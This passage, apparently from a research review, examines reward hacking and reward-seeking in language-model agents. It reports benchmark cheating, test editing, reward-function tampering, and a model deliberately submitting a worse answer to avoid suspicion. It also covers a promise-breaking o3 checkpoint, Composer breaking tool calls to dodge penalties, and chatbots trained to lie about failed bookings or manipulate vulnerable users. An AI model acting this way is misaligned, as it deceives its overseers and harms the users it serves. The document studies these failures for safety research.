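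Zhong and colleagues also compared agents that could submit only once with agents that could submit repeatedly and were told which tests had failed. The average rate of cheating was 33% with a single submission and 38% with repeated submissions. Seeing a bad score may make a model more likely to try cheating, but repeated submissions also give it more chances to cheat successfully, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

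The models were not being trained during the benchmark, so they received no reward for passing a test, but they may have learned to cheat in earlier training.

Agents can also try to learn how a scorer works when they cannot see inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked. METR describes the runs as evaluations, and it is unclear whether the scores were used in any training.

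### A reward the model never reads

A score can also shape an agent's behaviour without appearing in its prompt. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text for language models. Several of the puzzles keep two totals, an observed reward that a training program would use and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

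The prompts printed in the paper contain only the grid, the agent's symbol, the possible moves and, in some versions, the last few steps. They don't include points or a goal. So although the paper describes the observed reward as what the agent perceives, a frozen model that gets a high observed reward and a low hidden one has not been pursuing a score it could see.

In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward. In effect, the agent is tampering with the reward program's inputs. But a model that doesn't know it is supposed to water tomatoes could reach the bucket without trying to fool anyone.

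The boat race puzzle gives points for crossing arrows on a circular track. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow, which looks like specification gaming, but this earned only 9.4 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps, so at least part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

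A test of how a frozen model responds to visible points has to state them in the prompt. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) does this with another of the gridworlds. Its prompt states that an item is worth 5 points but leaves out that picking it up makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. An agent that takes the item is responding to a score it can read.

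Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward. After training, the two larger ones stepped back and forth in the boat race, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward close to 0, out of a maximum of about 50. In a puzzle where a shortcut costs points only if a supervisor is present, the largest model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward.

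These trained models gamed the specification through a complete reward channel, although their prompts never mentioned a reward. Reading an agent's prompt will therefore reveal the scores that steer it during a session, but ruling out a reward channel requires checking what the training program receives.

### Notes and instructions that outlast the session

A score that an agent sees at run time lasts longer if the agent records it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that change through their own experience, including some whose weights stay fixed while their memory grows. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench three times and summarised the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before it had any memory. The share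 of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

This is goal rewriting in the weak sense that the agent wrote text that changed what it would later agree to do. It doesn't show that the agent meant to loosen its own rules. The agent wrote the notes during ordinary repair work, and pages of advice on how to get code written may just make a model more likely to write code.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues put scores in the agent's memory. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. A service agent might learn that refunds bring high ratings and start offering them to customers who haven't asked. In one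 medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

The refunds are specification gaming, because the customers really are pleased and nobody has falsified a rating. The paper calls this "deployment-time reward hacking". Since the researchers wrote the histories, the 60% figure measures how easily a misleading record can sway a model, not how often agents build up such records on their own.

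As a safeguard, Tablan and colleagues accepted notes only after an attempt had ended. Waiting for the verdict keeps out guesses that turn out wrong, but these cases also show that it doesn't help when the verdict itself rewards the wrong thing. For example, a needless refund may still earn five stars.

Standing instructions carry a further risk, because an agent that can edit them can remove a rule as well as add a misleading precedent. Neither of these experiments tested rule removal. A coding agent whose notes record that long test runs led to low ratings for speed might delete its rule about running the full test suite and get better ratings from then on. It would be changing its own rules in response to a score, without any training program. If its operator also compared instruction files by rating and kept the best, the edited file could be the one kept, and the ratings would have become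 part of a reward channel.

With fixed weights, this kind of change is fairly easy to detect. The operator can keep every version of the files and run the same requests many times with the current files and with the originals. If nothing else in the set-up has changed, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the changed text.

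## Testing whether the model pursues reward that never reaches it

Replacing a score in an agent's prompt can show whether the agent responds to that score, but this test can't detect an agent that tries to satisfy a grader it only imagines. A frozen model could do this if training had left it in the habit of considering what a grader would reward. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether training has that effect, and in July 2026 a group at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure it.

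### The argument that reward only selects

In 2022 Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the word "reward" is misleading. In one of his examples, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations, mostly by strengthening its network's computations about rubbish and bins. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button itself if it later worked out that the button changes its network. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more, but the robot's training has never strengthened a wish to be trained. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something to want.

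Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee this, because selection equally favours anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal that is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their purpose. The robot may also have a reason to leave the button alone, like the chess agent that left its utility function alone. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that it would clear less if it became devoted to pressing the button.

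Some proofs guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume that the algorithm takes account of every situation the agent could reach, including the one where it presses the button. Turner points out that no real agent explores that thoroughly.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) compares this process to breeding dogs, rather than to the usual example of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the others. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. If a model were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious, and wake again slightly altered.

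This helps explain the result of an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Training had selected for running right as well as for reaching the coin, and the two looked the same until the coin moved.

Ringer concludes that a model's learned goal will never be "get more reward", because the model doesn't see the reward and could not want what it has never observed. But a student who never sees the marking scheme can still write for the examiner, and a model could act on its beliefs about a grader. Turner's essay was more cautious. He expected some agents to care weakly about reward, alongside other things, and said he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

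*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows Turner's claim to one that is easier to accept: current reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. It adds that people in the field are trying to build such systems, and may find a method that works if ordinary training doesn't.

### What pretraining changes

Unlike the rubbish robot, which starts out knowing nothing about reward, a language model starts reinforcement learning after being trained on textbooks on the subject, arguments about wireheading and stories about machines that cheat. It can therefore reason about a grader from the beginning, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher reward.

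Suppose a coding model thinks about what the grader checks in 5 of every 100 attempts. Those attempts pass 80% of the time and the others pass 60% of the time, so the average is 61%. The average advantage is +0.19 for attempts that involve thinking about the grader and −0.01 for the rest, so training with the policy-gradient rule will make such thinking more common. If both kinds of attempt passed equally often, the average advantages would be zero and training would make neither more common. The pressure is therefore greatest where the tests and the real task differ, because knowing about the tests helps most there.

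Turner has since accepted much of this. He used to argue that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system could have a concept of reward. He has withdrawn that argument because language models already have that concept. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks models may come to chase reward because they were trained on text that describes clever AIs doing so. He expects that a developer could easily get a model to prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

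He still defends the essay's main claims. He argues that almost all the reward hacking seen in recent models is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program, while his essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself. Some cases fall between the two. For example, a coding agent that edits a failing test has tampered with its grader, but it may only be trying to get its work accepted.

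Turner also doubts that a model's written reasoning can show what its motives are. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only mean that X is a good way to do the task. It could instead be repeating a phrase from its training text or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

He has, however, made a prediction that evidence could refute. It would fail if someone published a result showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that met three conditions:

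1. Given a clear choice, the system takes reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

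A stricter version of the prediction also requires evidence that the model did not learn the behaviour from text about misbehaving AI. Repeating the result with a model trained without such text could provide that evidence.

### Models that want to be kept

A model could fail Turner's test and still care more about being selected than about its work. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models that pursue reward, or something close to it in the chain of causes that determines which models survive. One kind is the familiar reward-seeker, which wants high reward for the current attempt. Another is the influence-seeker, which wants to be the model the developer deploys and will give up reward to achieve that.

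Redwood also describes a model that cares, at each action, only about the rewards that follow that action. Their total is called the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt. If that reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, every action in the attempt has a return of 1, so this model behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. Redwood thinks this model might be less dangerous, because seizing power with one action is nearly impossible and the model has less reason to coordinate its separate actions.

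Redwood finds all these goals about as plausible as reward-seeking, because they are just as simple. They also need less reasoning than scheming, in which a model plays along with training to serve some long-term plan. A schemer has to keep checking whether playing along still serves the plan. If it always does during training, the model may stop checking and become a fitness-seeker.

Redwood proposes "honest tests" to find reward-seekers. The developer gives the model real control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, tells it truthfully that it has this control, and watches what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developer will then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker should leave the reward alone and keep working, because it wants to be released. So neither an honest test nor Turner's test would distinguish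 an influence-seeker from a model that cares about its task.

Reward-seekers may also pass the test if they don't believe the offer. A model might reasonably suspect that the developer will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If developers train against the models they catch, later models may learn to distrust even tests that make real offers. Redwood is more worried that developers who remove every reward-seeker they detect may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect.

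### The tampering experiment of 2024

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a series of gameable tasks led language models, on rare occasions, to rewrite a reward function. The model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views in the first task, and by marking unfinished checklist items as done in a later one. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a version of its own code, including a function that computed its reward. They told the model that it was in training and let it plan in a scratchpad presented as unmonitored.

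The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials.

Turner cites this experiment as support for his own view, but he gives the count as 8 in 33,000, while Anthropic gives 45. Anthropic counted every trial in which the model changed the function to get a higher number. Turner describes his 8 in much the same way, but he was probably counting only the trials in which the model also altered the tests that could have exposed the change, since there were seven of those.

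Even the 45 cases may overstate how often the model sought reward. The user had asked only how many training episodes had run, and the code did not contain the answer. In some transcripts, the model edited the reward function for what looks like an ordinary programming reason and told the user. Readers of the transcripts objected to calling this "tampering". One of the researchers replied that a model asked for a count shouldn't edit its reward function, however good its intentions.

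The set-up was also confusing. According to the prompt, a separate reward model supplied the rewards, so the function in the folder was very unlikely to be the real one. Anthropic made no claim about how the models then in use would behave in realistic conditions.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves the user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about its grader.

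They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often suspect a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the user and the grader wanted different things, it took the prompt for a test and wrote what the user wanted. So the researchers instilled the belief through training instead:

1. They chose a harmless matter of style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
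2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's training grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. It wrote as many again in which users prefer for-loops.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study to predict the text of all these documents, much as in pretraining. The documents described what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
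4. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of answers that have the feature $f$, here comprehensions. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, here the users, and the subscripts show what each prefers. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%. The gap is 70 points, so the model mostly follows the grader's preference. The gap would be negative if the model followed the users' preference instead, and near zero if it followed neither.

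The researchers added the second party because of a problem in early trials. When they changed only one party's preference, models attributed it to the others too. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt its grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. A model that believes users want the opposite can't have this reason.

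For averages over several features, the paper compares log-odds. If the first copy shows the feature in a share $p_1$ of its answers and the second copy in a share $p_2$, the gap becomes

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A rise from 46% to 54% and a rise from 1% to 9% are both 8 percentage points, but in log-odds they are about 0.3 and 2.3. The second rise multiplies the odds almost tenfold. Using log-odds keeps a strong effect from looking small just because the model rarely uses the feature.

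To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original model already favoured the grader. Still, the result makes a change in a model's gap easier to interpret than the size of any single gap.

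### Results from o3 and from models that hack

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities. None of them had been through safety training, so these were not the o3 that the public used. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, to cover three matters of style, six pairings of parties and both directions. (The fourth party was a fictional set of EU regulations, included as something the model should care little about.)

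Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was pitted against. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers checked several explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving broken promises, and mixed on two other main sets of tasks.

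They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In the broken-promises test, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but must first promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
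|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader valued finishing changed little. Learning that the grader valued honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

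Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi's tendency to hack was weaker. OpenAI did not develop Kimi, so documents about OpenAI's grader may also have had less effect on it.

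A habit of editing tests would not by itself make a model switch to comprehensions. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gap suggests that these models had learned something broader about satisfying graders. This is better evidence that a model pursues reward than a high rate of cheating, because selection could produce cheating in a model that has no concept of a grader.

The evidence is limited because the o3 results come from one training run and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be reward-seeking, or it might not have adopted the new beliefs. The method also requires training copies of the model, so customers who can only send prompts can't use it.

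### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has checked its models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of a grader, and it reports the results in the system cards it publishes with new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of a study by Højmark and colleagues, summarises these findings. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the full paper, these included episodes where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

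Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic altered this activity to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

That fall suggests that Fable 5 was using its representations of the grader to score better, but it does not establish the motive. A model may reason about the grader to work out what an unclear task requires, as an employee might think about how the boss will read a report. Højmark and colleagues treat these findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

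Another case looks less like simple reward-seeking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. An influence-seeker might do this to avoid being withdrawn, but a reward-seeker might also do it if it expected to lose its reward if caught. We can't tell which from a single episode.

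### Whether any model meets Turner's test

None of these results meets all three of Turner's conditions.

| Evidence | Takes reward over the task more than 70% of the time? | Comes from standard reinforcement learning? | Acts on the signal itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 model | No, it tampered in about 0.14% of trials | No, Anthropic built the tasks to reward dishonesty | Yes, in some trials |
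| Late o3 checkpoint, broken promises | Not tested | Largely, though researchers implanted the beliefs | No |
| Redwood's test-editing models | Not shown across diverse tasks | Partly, in tasks that allowed test-editing | Yes, by editing test files |

The late o3 checkpoint's 87% is above Turner's threshold, but it measures a different choice. The model could both finish the task and satisfy the grader by breaking its promise, so it gave up honesty rather than the task.

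Another of the o3 tests is closer to what Turner had in mind. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. In one published example, a late checkpoint answered 4, which would earn reward without completing the task. However, the researchers chose the example, and the prompt revealed the grader's preference. Across their reward-seeking tests, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. Even if all of those actions counted, the rate would be below 70%. Answering 4 also leaves the grader unchanged, so it wouldn't meet the third condition.

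Redwood's models do tamper with the grader. When no legitimate program can pass a set of tests, they edit the tests, which earns the reward without completing the task. But training had rewarded them for doing this on similar tasks, so the result doesn't establish the preference Turner asks for, which would hold across different kinds of work.

So Turner's prediction stands for now. It sets a demanding standard, though, and a model can fall well short of it and still be untrustworthy. Someone who relies on an agent's reports has more reason to worry about the model lying when it thinks its grader prefers lies than about it overwriting a number in a computer's memory.

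### With no grader to please

A reward-seeker's behaviour is hardest to predict when nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it was trained to track is then undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developer wanted. It might also treat something else as its grader, such as a reviewer or a visible test in the case of a coding agent. Højmark and colleagues count monitors, which watch deployed agents, as graders too.

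Redwood Research thinks much depends on whether the model "conditions" on being in training. Suppose a frozen agent has to fix an error in how a program handles dates, the only test is weak, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in training. A model that conditions ignores the 80% chance that it isn't and does whatever it thinks would score well, which may mean doing only enough to pass the weak test. A model that doesn't condition gives little weight to what it thinks the grader wants, so its other motives count for more. Those motives might lead it to do careful work that no test would check, or something worse than a grader would have allowed.

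A model that stops pursuing reward whenever it thinks it is deployed will sometimes do so by mistake during training and lose reward, so training somewhat discourages this behaviour. But this pressure may be weak if real work makes the model more confident that it is deployed than training ever did.

A developer could give an agent the same jobs with and without signs of grading, and have people inspect the work. If the work gets worse when the signs disappear, the agent is probably responding to the prospect of a grade. If it stays the same, the agent may not be pursuing grades, or it may assume it is always in training. The contrastive method can help tell these two explanations apart, because it changes what the agent thinks the grader wants without changing the signs of grading.

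Redwood expects that developers may train reward-seekers on real work so that they behave well when deployed. An agent that acts as though it might be in training would then sometimes be in training, and the scores from those sessions would change its weights.

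## Tracing user feedback into the next version of the model

Cursor already trains some of its models on customers' real work. The simplest case is Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how that keypress ends up changing the model's weights.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

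$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Policy-gradient training therefore teaches the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

In each round, Cursor sends the latest weights to users, collects their reactions and calculates the next update, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The rounds are short because the policy-gradient formula holds only for suggestions that the current weights produced. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and ignored fewer.

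### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Each cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a date function, accepts its edit, deletes the edit forty minutes later and types "still wrong".

1. The editor on the programmer's computer records what happened to the edit and what the programmer typed next.
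2. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens from such sessions and turn them into rewards. A deleted edit and an annoyed reply would presumably lower the reward.
3. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, whose sessions supply the data for the next cycle.

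This is a complete reward channel in a product people use every day. Composer still trains mostly in simulated coding environments, but Cursor added real sessions because it finds users much harder to simulate than computers. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes something similar for language models in general, on the grounds that no set of prepared tasks can cover everything people will ask for.

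Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, on the retrained Composer 1.5. The retrained agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or a margin of error.

By avoiding risky edits, an agent can also raise the share of its edits that last. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are risky, and users keep 95% of easy edits and 50% of risky ones. An agent that attempts everything makes 77 lasting edits out of 100. If it attempts all the easy requests but only 10 of the risky ones, it makes 62 lasting edits out of 70. The share that lasts rises from 77% to 89%, but users get fewer lasting edits. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point, though Jackson and colleagues don't say whether this affected the A/B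 test.

### How discarding failures rewarded them

When Composer wrote an invalid tool call, Cursor originally threw the example away instead of training on it. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

To see how this can happen, suppose Composer faces 100 hard tasks (the numbers here are invented). On each one, it makes a real attempt with probability 0.9 and writes a broken call with probability 0.1. One in five real attempts succeeds. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure.

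A single weight $w$, which starts at 2.20, controls the choice. Raising $w$ makes attempts more likely. Each example changes $w$ in proportion to its reward times the gradient of its log-probability, which is +0.1 for an attempt and −0.9 for a broken call. The calculation uses the raw reward, as Jain's formula does, because a customer usually sends a request only once, so there are no other answers to compare with the first.

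| What happens | Number of tasks | Reward × gradient, summed, if Cursor discards broken calls | The same sum if broken calls count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 18 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Attempt fails | 72 | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| Broken call | 10 | 0 | +9.0 |
| Total | 100 | −5.4 | +3.6 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, discarding the broken calls lowers $w$ to 1.66, and attempts fall from 90% to 84%. Broken calls become more common, even though the training program never rewarded one, because the two shares must add up to 100%. If Cursor kept training on batches like this one, attempts would fall to 70% after a second update and 40% after a third.

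If broken calls count as failures, attempts rise to 93% after one update. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

An attempt that succeeds with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $2q-1$, while a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0. Breaking the call therefore yields a higher expected reward exactly when the chance of success is below 50%. Tab learns when to show nothing in the same way, because showing nothing gets a reward of 0. Cursor chose that zero deliberately for Tab and created one by accident for Composer. Once a broken call gets a reward of $-1$, an attempt with even a small chance of success has a higher expected reward.

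Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and deliberately broke its calls. They may be right, but they don't publish any of the model's reasoning, and selection alone could produce the same behavior.

This exploit is tampering, because a broken call kept a failure out of the training data and so changed how Cursor collected the score. Cursor's filter was presumably meant to remove unusable examples, but Composer's behaviour turned it into a way of removing failures. The case is mild, since Composer altered no code or records. One could also call it specification gaming, because the filter worked exactly as written.

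Composer's other exploit was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. This is specification gaming, because Cursor recorded and scored the questions as usual. It is also harder to fix, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and counting every question as a failure would teach it to guess. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have dropped sharply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but doesn't give the new formula.

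### Training on users who can be manipulated

A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can deceive or flatter the people who rate it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with language models playing the users and supplying the ratings. They collected conversations, trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the updated model.

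In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, but its booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model was telling them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described personal problems and gave good ratings to replies that supported harmful wishes. The trained model told a chef who had given up heroin that taking a small dose before a stressful evening would be fine.

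The false booking is tampering with the inputs, since the user rates a false account of what happened. Encouraging the chef is specification gaming, because his rating accurately reflects what he wanted to hear.

The researchers then repeated the personal-problems experiment with only 2% of users open to this kind of manipulation. The model could see a stored profile with clues to each user's character, and it learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and sensible advice to nearly everyone else. In one example, a man wrote that he kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model praised his courage and offered to help him find the causes when his profile described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance when it described him as gullible.

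Training favours this because it raises the average rating. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 to sensible advice and −1 to harmful advice, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice gets an average of 0.96, while giving each user the advice they like gets 1.00. A company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but those tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. A model trained with 2% manipulable users scored about the same as the original.

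The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model started talking users out of booking. When one user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a trailer or a shorter film first, without mentioning that its tool had failed.

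Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful replies. We therefore can't infer from their results how common such ratings are among real users, but the 2% experiment suggests that they can have an effect even when they are uncommon.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect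 of the ratings.

User approval was part of the reward that changed this model's weights, and it also influenced the decision to release the new version. In an A/B test before the release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

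Two days after the full release, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Do real users make hacks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because a model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and scores its work. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw they can fix.

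Training on real work removes one kind of cheating. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that earn reward there. In a real session there is no fake environment to recognise, but if the model does try a trick, it does so while working for a customer.

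The two exploits at Cursor are weak evidence for the company's claim. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed customers, but that could not lower the reward while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor says it caught the other exploit, needless questions, through monitoring.

A simulation with good monitoring can also expose reward hacking without help from users. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that these tasks led to more reward hacking, which Cursor found with automated monitoring tools.

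Meta provides a more direct test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one. They first trained a reward model on a million responses, some with hearts and some without, to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained a chatbot using those predictions and rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

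| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when a conversation is ending, and the models learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it in reply after reply, even to someone who was typing gibberish. Real users still gave this version the most hearts. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading its responses.

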